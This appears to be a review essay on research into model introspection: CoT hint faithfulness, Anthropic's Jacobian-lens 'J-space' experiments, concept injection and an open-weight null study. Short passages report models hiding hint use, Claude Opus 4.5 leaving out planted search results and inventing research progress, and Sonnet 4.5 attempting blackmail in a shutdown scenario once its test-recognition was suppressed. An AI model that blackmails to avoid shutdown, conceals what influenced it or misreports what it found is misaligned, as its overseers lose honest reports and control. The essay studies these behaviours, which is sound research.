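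It is harder to establish whether a model can report that it used a hint, because it can see the hint in its prompt and guess that it mattered. The right comparison is between answers that match the hint only because of it and answers that would have matched it anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin call the first kind *motivated* and the second *aligned*. Their probes, applied at the end of the reasoning, distinguished the two better than GPT-5 nano did, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, reasoning and answer.

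So the models' activity contained information about the hint's effect that GPT-5 nano couldn't get from the text. To find out whether the models can report that information, researchers could ask the original model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and calculate an AUROC over motivated and aligned cases. GPT-5 nano's score on the same cases would show how well a model could do by inferring from the text alone.

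Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes could also predict which answers would be motivated, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then justify it. But the probes might have detected that the model was unsure of the answer, since a hint is more likely to change an uncertain answer. Training a probe on the same questions without hints would test this.

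Some uses of a hint may be hard to report because the hint doesn't take effect at a single moment. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a subtle bias builds up during the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. A model may also lack access to its own methods. For example, it might describe adding two numbers the way schools teach it when its internal computation works differently.

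Training can get models to mention some of the hints they would otherwise leave out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes four training methods that made models mention hints much more often on arithmetic problems. Their answers also came to depend more on the written reasoning, so the models hadn't just learned to add a sentence about the hint.

Dhoot and colleagues found changes in the other direction when they compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved during training. After an early stage of training on example responses, the model left out 43% of the simple hints it followed. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it left out 57%. The earlier version often wrote that its own calculation disagreed with the metadata and that it would go with the metadata, while the later version tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer.

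A model may also fail to mention a flaw in its reasoning because it can't recognise the flaw. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this by asking models to check their own earlier reasoning in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its responses where people had confirmed one, and the paper took such results as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also wrongly flagged 40 of its other 56 responses (71%), so flagging all 13 is weak evidence that it recognised the flaws, let alone that it was aware of them while writing.

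In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), researchers asked a model for prime numbers far along the sequence, such as the 9,950th, and confirmed that it couldn't give them unaided. When they gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut", it answered correctly. The model almost certainly used the hint, so no correction for chance is needed. When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, the model didn't reveal the hint, but a second model that read its internal activity could detect the shortcut.

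The second model read the original model's activity at the user's message, before the answer, so it may have detected only that the prompt contained a shortcut. The word "top-secret" also gave the original model a reason not to mention the shortcut. Repeating the question with a shortcut that the user describes as public would help show whether the original model couldn't report it or was withholding it.

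## Using a passage's language or a line's length without putting it into words

To write text in lines of equal width, a language model has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. If it breaks the lines in the right places, the length must have influenced what it wrote. But the text doesn't show whether the model could also have stated the length as a number. The hint experiments left a similar doubt, because a model that doesn't mention a hint may have nothing to report or may be leaving it out.

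In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find information that a model holds internally in a form it is ready to put into words. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector to the residual stream halfway through a model. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vectors, which determine the probabilities of the next words. If the added vector is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect. A *Jacobian* is a table of numbers that gives the effect of adding a small vector in any direction.

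The effect of a push depends on the prompt. A push that makes "spider" more likely in a story about an attic may do nothing in a recipe. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over the positions in each passage:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ at or after t.

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. Averaging favours changes that make a word more likely, immediately or later, in many contexts over changes that do so in only one.

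The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses this average to turn activity from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words. The researchers multiply a vector h by J(ℓ) and treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)).

W is the matrix the model uses to score every token, *norm* is a rescaling step before it, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A linear probe could detect "spider" only if a researcher had thought to train one for it.

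Multiplying W by J(ℓ) also gives a direction in the residual stream for each token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a long enough sum of these J-lens vectors could reproduce any activity at all. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as everything that a short sum can reproduce:

c₁·v₁ + c₂·v₂ + … + cₖ·vₖ,

where each v is a J-lens vector, none of the c's is negative, and k is usually no more than 25. To split a vector, they find the short sum that comes closest to it and count the remainder as lying outside the J-space. The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. It held recognisable ideas only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and after that it mostly held the next token.

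To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, the researchers swap two words. They write the activity as

h = a·v(spider) + b·v(ant) + r,

where r is everything at right angles to both vectors, and replace it with

h′ = b·v(spider) + a·v(ant) + r.

After this swap, the model's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step made the matching new answer the most probable one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model then worked out the answer from the new animal, and that the swap didn't change the answer directly through some "8" contained in the "spider" vector.

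### A small part with most of the influence

Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens from effects on words, so changing J-lens vectors changes what the model says, as expected. A more informative test is whether the rest of the model's activity could do the same. They recorded the activity after prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a vector for each concept. They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

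The model then had to think of, say, a sport and name it. The researchers swapped its choice for a sport outside its ten most probable answers, using one part of the concept vectors at a time. Swapping the J-space part brought the new sport into the top five answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on only 5%. Even that small effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so it must have passed through the J-space. (Experiments with concept injection gave a similar result.)

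The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, but a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length, since √0.065 is about 0.25. The experiment therefore compares how effective the two kinds of direction are per unit of change, and is weaker evidence of how much each contributes at its natural size.

The separation was also less clear for reasoning. On 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder redirected it 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates of the middle step fixed, so activity outside the J-space evidently changes the answer mostly by changing what enters the J-space later.

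### Spanish passages and line breaks

Gurnee and colleagues drew on *global workspace theory*, an account of human consciousness, for their main predictions. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) credit the original idea to Bernard Baars and describe a version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that handle tasks such as vision and movement separately and without awareness. We become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to all these processors at once, including those that produce speech.

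If the J-space has a similar role in a model, reports and flexible reasoning should depend on it, while routine predictions should not. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then repeated each task after swapping the language's J-lens vector for another language's at the question's tokens.

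After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted, even though the swap should have made the rest of the passage count as French too.

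The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output about equally often in all the tasks. So the model had the language in a form it could report even while it continued the passage. It used this J-space representation to choose an author, but not to choose the next Spanish word. When we say a model used a representation, we should therefore specify what it used it for.

The continuation probably relied on the passage, because the swap changed only the question's tokens and attention could still draw on every Spanish word before them. Those words were also available when the model wrongly answered "French", so their availability alone doesn't explain why the two results differed. But a model could write Spanish without using the language's name, since each Spanish word already makes more Spanish likely.

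For line length, the researchers used eleven multi-line passages. In one task, the model had to continue the passage and break the lines at the right width. In another, it had to state how many characters a line contained. In a third, it had to give the first letter of that number, which required using the number without writing it down. The swap exchanged each number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties at every position.

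| Task | Was the language or number in the J-space? | What the swap did in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Name an author in that language | Yes | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Nothing: the model still wrote Spanish |
| Detect a change of language | Yes | Nothing: the model still detected it |
| Continue with correct line breaks | Almost never | Nothing: the line break stayed in place |
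| State the line's length | Yes | 46 became 65 |
| Give the number's first letter | Yes, and more often | F became S |

The answer after the swap should have been 66 but was 65. In another example, with a 40-character line, the lens gave "forty" but also 39, 41 and 43, so the model may represent lengths only approximately.

The swap did not change the line breaks, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the J-space held almost no numbers during that task, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The stronger evidence is that the model broke the lines correctly while the numbers were missing, so it must have encoded the length in some other form and used it. In the language experiment, the word was present and the swap still made no difference. The two experiments therefore show two different ways a model can use information without relying on a reportable version of it.

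### Questions that change what they measure

The model could state the line's length when asked, so the length was reportable by the usual definition. But the number appeared in the J-space only when the task required it. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could produce the number when asked, but not that it had the number ready while it was breaking lines.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When the model had to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words at any position in the passage. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" were among them at three positions. The researchers found the same pattern with tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. In every case the model's predicted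 word fitted the property, whether or not the property's name was in the J-space.

A question can therefore change what it is meant to measure, as in the study of people's awareness that Shanks and St. John cited.

When a prompt named a concept without any instruction to think about it, the concept entered the J-space on most trials. Telling the model *not* to think about it did little to reduce this. So if a researcher asks "Did you notice the false invoice?" and then finds "false" and "invoice" in the J-space, that is no evidence that the model had noticed anything before the question.

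Putting the question after the passage offers some protection, because the question then can't affect the lens's readings at the passage's tokens. If the question comes first, as in the adjective experiment, the researcher needs a second run with a neutral question.

An instruction can also add to the J-space a property that the text doesn't have. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens's ranking. They also had a probe that distinguished the two languages using only activity outside the J-space. The instruction hardly changed the probe's reading, but real Python code did change it. They got the same result with tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each kind of property. A genuine past-tense sentence could also move the tense probe by six standard deviations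 while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Either measurement can show an effect without the other, so a researcher who wants to know how the model encoded a text shouldn't rely on the J-space alone.

### Removing the J-space

The swaps change one word at a time, but Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing much of the J-space at once. At each token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors from the model's activity, except those for words the intact model was likely to output next. They varied the range of layers and measured the effect on 14 tasks.

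Even the heaviest version had almost no effect on some tasks, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU, judging whether a review was positive, picking the odd one out, and finding the answer to a question in a given text. Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on other tasks, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, quiz questions without answer options, and questions that required two steps of reasoning. With the heaviest version, it got almost none of the two-step questions right.

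The model might have kept its ability to select answers and copy text, but struggled to compose something from what it had inferred. This describes the results better than the familiar pattern in which recognition survives and recall fails. That pattern fits in part, because the model could still choose a correct option but had trouble producing an answer. However, summarising and translating also suffered, and neither requires recall, since the text is in the prompt. Finding an answer in a given text does require the model to produce words, but it can copy them.

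A difference in difficulty could also explain much of the result. Suppose the removal lowers the probability of the right answer to a quiz question from 0.6 to 0.05, and some wrong answer has a probability of 0.08. The model gets the open question wrong. But if the same question comes with four options, and the three wrong ones have probabilities of 0.01 each, the model still picks the right one. The damage to the stored fact is the same in both cases, but it causes an error only on the open question.

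The comparison with Haiku counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the removal merely made Sonnet a weaker model. We would expect a weaker model to lose some ground on hard multiple-choice questions too, but Sonnet stayed near its original score on those while dropping below Haiku on other tasks. However, the tasks also differed in subject matter, answer length and number of steps. A fairer test would ask the same questions with and without answer options, using formats and difficulties at which the intact model does equally well. It would be even better to find another kind of damage that hurts multiple choice and spares open answers.

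The researchers did compare one set of problems in two formats. On the GSM8K maths problems, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps do some of the work that the J-space would otherwise do. The model can read an intermediate result from the page instead of holding it internally. (Direct answers are also harder to begin with, so this comparison doesn't remove the problem either.)

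Anthropic's summary of the research lists "recalling simple facts" among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. This is hard to reconcile with the drop on open quiz questions, unless those questions don't count as simple. Many quiz questions describe the answer indirectly and so require some inference.

A swap can change a model's answer even about a very simple fact. When the researchers replaced one country's vector with another's in prompts such as "the capital of France is", the model gave the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 trials. Replacing information with something false is a different test from removing it, though, because a model may be able to recall a capital without the J-space and still be misled if the J-space contains the wrong country.

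### Eighty-word lists and fake search results

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model lists of 80 words and read the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time. That number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out. A single layer usually had only one or two.

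The results were very different for lists from one category. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already gave "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within a few items, it gave nearly all 80 animals on the list, including those the model had not reached yet. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens's output after a single colour word.

The animal result is not evidence that the model remembers individual words. A test that counted a word such as "whale" as remembered because it was in the J-space would have a false-alarm rate for unread words nearly as high as its hit rate for words the model had read. The J-space seems to hold the category, spread across the words that belong to it.

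The figure of six is how many unrelated words the model has in a reportable form at one moment, by one way of counting. It isn't a limit on what the model can remember, because attention can still go back to a word in the prompt after that word has left the J-space. A cut-off other than the top 25 would give a different number, although the difference between related and unrelated lists remained at other cut-offs.

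The J-space can also hold a judgment that the model never mentions. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 could search for whatever it was curious about, and it looked up recent research on how models work internally. The tester returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had closed its research team in that field and released unsafe models. Opus didn't mention any of this, and instead described progress that it had invented. While it was reading the results, the lens's top words included "fake", "fraud", "poison", "prompt" and "injection". (A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it.)

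Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model recognised the results as fake and left them out for that reason. The readout supports the first claim, but the second is less certain because they report no attempt to remove those words' vectors in this case and see whether the response changed. It would also help to know how often "fake" appears in the readout when a model reads genuine but surprising search results.

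The researchers made such a change in another test. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant which learnt that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens gave words such as "fake" and "fictional", and without any intervention the model said in 71% of responses, in its reasoning, that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, that share fell to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 responses to 13. The model's recognition that the scenario was artificial had therefore been affecting what it did as well as what it said.

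### Naming a concept and avoiding it

People may use a memory deliberately, or a word may come to mind because they saw it recently. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced *process dissociation* to separate these two influences. It compares a task in which both influences work together with one in which they work against each other.

Suppose people study a list that includes "river" and later have to complete the fragment "riv__". In the *inclusion* task, they should use a word from the list, or otherwise the first word that comes to mind. In the *exclusion* task, they must use a word that was *not* on the list. Anyone who deliberately remembers "river" will then avoid it, and only people who don't remember it will write it by accident. If C is the chance of controlled memory and A the chance that the word comes to mind automatically, then

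inclusion = C + A(1 − C),

exclusion = A(1 − C).

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives C. If people write "river" 70% of the time in the inclusion task and 30% in the exclusion task, C is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and A is 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

The value of A depends on the assumption that the two influences are independent. If the word came to mind automatically whenever people remembered it deliberately, A would be 0.7. If the two never happened together, A would be 0.3. C would be 0.4 in all three cases, provided that people can remember the word equally well in both tasks. A complete analysis would also account for people who write "river" without having studied it.

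Dehaene and Naccache suggested this kind of test to the Anthropic team, who adapted it for Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt implied something without naming it, as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. The model then had to name either the country or one that the sentence was *not* describing. Gurnee and colleagues kept 63 items on which the intact model did both reliably. They then removed the implied concept's J-lens vector from either the earlier or the later part of the middle layers.

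Removing the J-space version of the concept from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. So the model seems to need the early J-space version to avoid saying the word, but not to say it. This fits Jacoby's distinction between controlled use and automatic processing, which can be enough for naming but not for avoidance.

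The researchers selected items with very few avoidance failures, which left more room for failures to increase than to decrease, so almost any disturbance might have raised them. To check this, they removed the vector of another concept from the same category, such as a different country, and failures rose only slightly.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Early removal harmed avoidance and spared naming, while late removal harmed naming and, if anything, helped avoidance. Psychologists call this a double dissociation. The late result is not very surprising, though, because the late vector mostly pushes the model towards saying the word, so removing it was bound to make naming harder and avoiding easier.

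Jacoby's equations also work poorly for this experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model names France 95% of the time and fails to avoid it 3% of the time, and that early removal raises only the failures, to 15%. C would fall from 0.92 to 0.80, as one might expect. But A would double, from 0.03/0.08 to 0.15/0.20, although the researchers had only removed something. When naming is close to perfect, the estimate of A depends on the few remaining cases. The model's control over what it names may also differ between the two instructions, which would make the equations invalid. The change in avoidance failures alone is easier to interpret.

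### Reservations and replications

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research but describe several differences between the J-space and the human workspace. One is *ignition*. In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden burst of activity across much of the brain, while a slightly weaker stimulus fades. Dehaene and Naccache wanted evidence that information enters the J-space in the same all-or-nothing way.

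Gurnee and colleagues later tested for ignition by blending the input vectors for two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other, switching sharply between them as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.

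They also thought that 25 active J-lens vectors was a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. The list experiment partly answered this, since the 25 vectors often describe a few ideas from several angles. Tasks also interfered with each other somewhat when the model had to do them at the same time. When it had to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the answer appeared in the J-space on 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when it also had to think about something unrelated, such as citrus fruits.

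Other differences come from how transformers work. In the brain, activity loops back and keeps a thought going, while a transformer's activity passes through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache therefore suggested testing whether the J-space helps the model bridge a gap in time. In preliminary results, the model learned sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as one that began with "violin" and ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired its predictions when many other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. Predicting across a longer gap may also be harder in general, which could explain the result.

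Dehaene and Naccache's theory inspired the experiments, and they exchanged drafts and ideas with the Anthropic team, so they are not entirely outside observers. They also go further than Gurnee and colleagues, who describe what the J-space does and take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

A more practical limitation is that the lens has one vector for each token, so it can miss ideas that need several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the researcher has to connect. The lens found the unstated step in a reasoning question much less often when that step was a word of several tokens. A version the researchers built for longer words did about equally well for words of every length, but it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and gave the final answer too early.

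This limitation matters most when the lens finds nothing. The line-length result depends on the lens finding no numbers, and the lens worked poorly on numbers in another test. When the researchers swapped small number words in the same way as countries, the answer followed the new number in none of 48 trials. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match their J-lens vectors. But the lens found line lengths when the model was asked for them, and swapping them changed the answers, so the lens can detect them at least sometimes. The same problem applies to the layers before the J-space begins, since the lens may be unable to read what they contain.

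Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude's internal activity because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but the team has released code for the lens, and others have applied it to open models. Anthropic's collection of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes one from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, also reproduces a small example on an open model. The language and line-length experiments used only eight and eleven passages, so they would be especially worth repeating with more.

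## Asking models whether their internal activity was altered

In *concept injection*, a researcher adds a vector that represents a concept to a model's internal activity, then asks the model what it notices. The researcher can check the reply because they know whether a vector was added, which concept it represented and where it acted. They have no such record when they ask a model which clause decided its answer. The prompt is the same on every trial, so the model can't find the right answer in the text.

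### Injecting a concept into Claude

Lindsey (2026) ran this test on nine released versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made each concept vector by subtracting the average activity for other words from the activity for a word such as "dust", much as Gurnee and colleagues did.

He then told the model in a prompt that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On sham trials, he added nothing.

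Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own reply, as happened with some injections in late layers. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, referred to its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

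Opus 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. For a yes-or-no answer,

AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2,

so these rates give an AUROC of 0.60. Counting the zero as half a false alarm gives a d-prime of about 1.7. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could still get through 100 sham trials without one, and its d-prime would be about 1.0. Choosing the best layer and strength favours the model, but requiring it to name the concept makes the test stricter than a plain yes or no.

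Opus 4.1 often missed weak injections. When the injected concept was "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had clearly affected the reply, but the model did not report it as injected. Strong injections dominated the reply, and the model sometimes described the concept as if it could see it.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

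Lindsey considers a model introspectively aware when its description of an internal state meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, which means that a different state would have led to a different description. The state's influence on the description must be *internal*, so it can't pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must have a *metacognitive representation* of the state, which means that it registers something about the state before describing it.

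The last criterion excludes some replies that meet the others. Suppose a researcher injects a vector for "love" and asks what the model is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it would without the injection, and the vector makes "love" the most likely next word. The reply is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may have registered nothing about its own state.

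Pushing a model's internal activity towards "dust" doesn't obviously make it more likely to say "yes" when asked whether it has an injected thought, so a correct "yes" is harder to explain as a direct effect of the injection. Lindsey regards that answer as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but acknowledges that he hasn't shown one directly.

Injecting a vector such as "dust" might also produce a "yes" by making the model agree more often in general. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and injection didn't increase the number of "yes" answers. But if the model was confident in those answers, the check could miss a vector that made it slightly less sure of everything, since that could change a hesitant "no" but not a confident one.

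Alternatively, the model might say "yes" because that answer lets it talk about dust. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt in which the model had to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention dust whichever answer it gave, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

The results depended heavily on whether the prompt explained injected thoughts. When Lindsey left the explanation out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

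### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported a much larger test, with over 78,000 measurements. It used eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and questions from 12 standard benchmarks. While a model read a question, Ferrara altered part of its activity, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In the main test, he asked this before the model had written anything.

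Ferrara made most of the changes to the residual stream at layer 16. In a broader test on three models, he also altered attention heads and features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into recurring patterns. Unlike the "dust" change, these changes had no known meaning, so he couldn't ask the models to name a concept and then check their answers.

He planned three controls, but carried out only the sham runs in full.

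| Control | What it is meant to rule out | How far the study carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham runs, with the same question and no change | A habit of saying yes or no | Throughout |
| Random changes that disturb the model's output as much as the intended change | Noticing disruption of any kind | Achieved for Qwen2.5-7B. The random change was about 40% too disruptive for Mistral-7B, and the other six models got random changes of a standard size |
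| An unaltered model that sees only the visible text | Inferring the change from the output | Only the weakest of three planned observers. In the main test it saw just the question, because there was no output yet |

Ferrara's headline AUROC is about 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. The models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, so he also calculated how large an advantage the data could still allow:

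largest advantage = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error,

where z depends on how confident the researcher wants to be. The result was less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. A model that performed like Opus 4.1 would have had an advantage of about 10 points, so this test would not have missed it.

However, this narrow bound comes from only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight had 508 usable pairs and gave a d-prime of 0.00 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.04). Two of the eight contributed just 10 and 12 pairs because they rarely gave an answer the software could read.

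Two thirds of the pairs used for the narrow bound came from Qwen2.5-7B, which never reported a change in the eight-model comparison, even when there was one. Mistral-7B reported a change on about 90% of sham trials. Such constant answers keep the AUROC close to 0.5 regardless of what the models encode, so the bound is good evidence about how these models answer this question, but weaker evidence about what they could report under a different prompt.

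Another result is hard to reconcile with Ferrara's conclusion that none of the models could tell. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after random changes than after the intended ones. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of random-change trials, 6.7% of intended-change trials and 4.5% of sham trials. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance rather than to the particular part he altered. But he had asked whether the computation had changed, so "yes" is the right answer after a random change.

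If we count the random changes as real cases, GLM-4-9B has a d-prime of about 1.4 and an AUROC of 0.67. These figures come from only 24 benchmark questions. The random changes may also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which Lindsey's check with unrelated questions would help to settle. Even so, the null result seems to depend heavily on which change the researcher makes.

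### Changes a probe can find but the model denies

Ferrara trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to tell altered runs from sham runs. At layer 16, where he made the change, the probe for Qwen classified 95.8% of 48 new examples correctly, and the probe for Mistral 75.0%. He also retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels, and none of the retrained probes did as well. Probes at later layers made no errors. So both models encoded the change, and the information was still present near the output.

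However, the signal may not have reached the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The probes averaged the activity over all the prompt's tokens, so testing this would require a probe restricted to the last one.

Each probe also had 144 labelled examples to learn from, while the models had none. Ferrara's next experiment made the comparison fairer by training Qwen2.5-7B to report changes, using 400 altered and 400 sham examples. He then tested it on changes in 100 new directions. It answered correctly on all 100 altered and 100 sham trials. Its d-prime was 5.15, the highest possible with that many trials under his correction for perfect rates.

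This shows that the scoring can detect a successful report and that a model of this size can learn to make one. It doesn't show that the original model had a route from the altered activity to its answer, because training may have built that route. Also, the trained model's activity at the first three tokens was replaced with a random vector, whereas many of the changes in the main tests only made existing activity stronger or weaker.

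The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with a readable answer, so its yes-or-no AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its average stated confidence was lower on altered trials (0.62) than on sham trials (0.86). Using low confidence as the sign of a change gives an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara singled out this effect as the largest among eight models, so the result needs repeating. A model might also lose confidence after any disruption without detecting that its activity had been altered. Comparing its confidence after intended and random changes would help test this, and Qwen2.5-7B is the only model in which both kinds of change were equally disruptive.

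### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argues that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require *privileged access*, meaning that the answer depends on the model's internal state and can't come from the input alone. It must also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "this answer was a guess".

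They first looked at studies in which models seemed to report their own activity without any injection. Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activity along a direction as it processed sentences about everyday behaviour, some of which described ethical violations, and labelled each sentence "high" or "low" accordingly. The model then saw labelled examples and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, apparently by reading its own activity.

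The model may not have needed to consult its activity to predict the labels, even though they came from that activity. If "high" mostly meant unethical, the model only had to judge how ethical the sentences were. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input vectors of the words, before the model's layers had processed them. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activity, this classifier did at least as well as the model.

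Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found much the same. They asked models to report which was stronger, a fact the model had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. The original models scored 42–54% on labels with three possible values, while a classifier given only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50–57%.

These results show that the models could have used the input instead of their internal states, not that they did. Singh and colleagues also defined labels using a probe trained on randomly assigned categories, so that the labels had no connection with meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. That fits their explanation, but the model may instead have some access to its activity and be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples.

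Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues object that every injection also puts the model in an unusual state. A model could answer "yes" in response to anything unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activity from an odd prompt.

They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both models also frequently classified the gaslight trials as injected thoughts.

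On its own, this is a minor mistake, because the only answers available were an injected thought or no disturbance, and being told to obsess about something is a disturbance. But when Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models still failed. Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, then failed when given three answers.

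Even a model that passed this version might lack second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state. They conclude that researchers need evidence about both how a model produces the report and how often the report is right.

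### Detecting a change without identifying it

According to Singh and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic* (2026) that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept.

Lindsey found something similar with random vectors, which had no known meaning. Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were much stronger than the usual concept vectors, and even then on only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey saw no pattern in the concepts it named, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". He suspects that the model made up these concepts but may really have detected the vectors.

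Naming an injected concept is less impressive than it sounds, because the vector for "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely. A model that has said "yes" for any reason may then name the right concept. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the small J-space part of a concept vector accounted for most of this effect. Lindsey considers detection of the injection harder to explain, because the model has to compare its state with what the context would normally produce.

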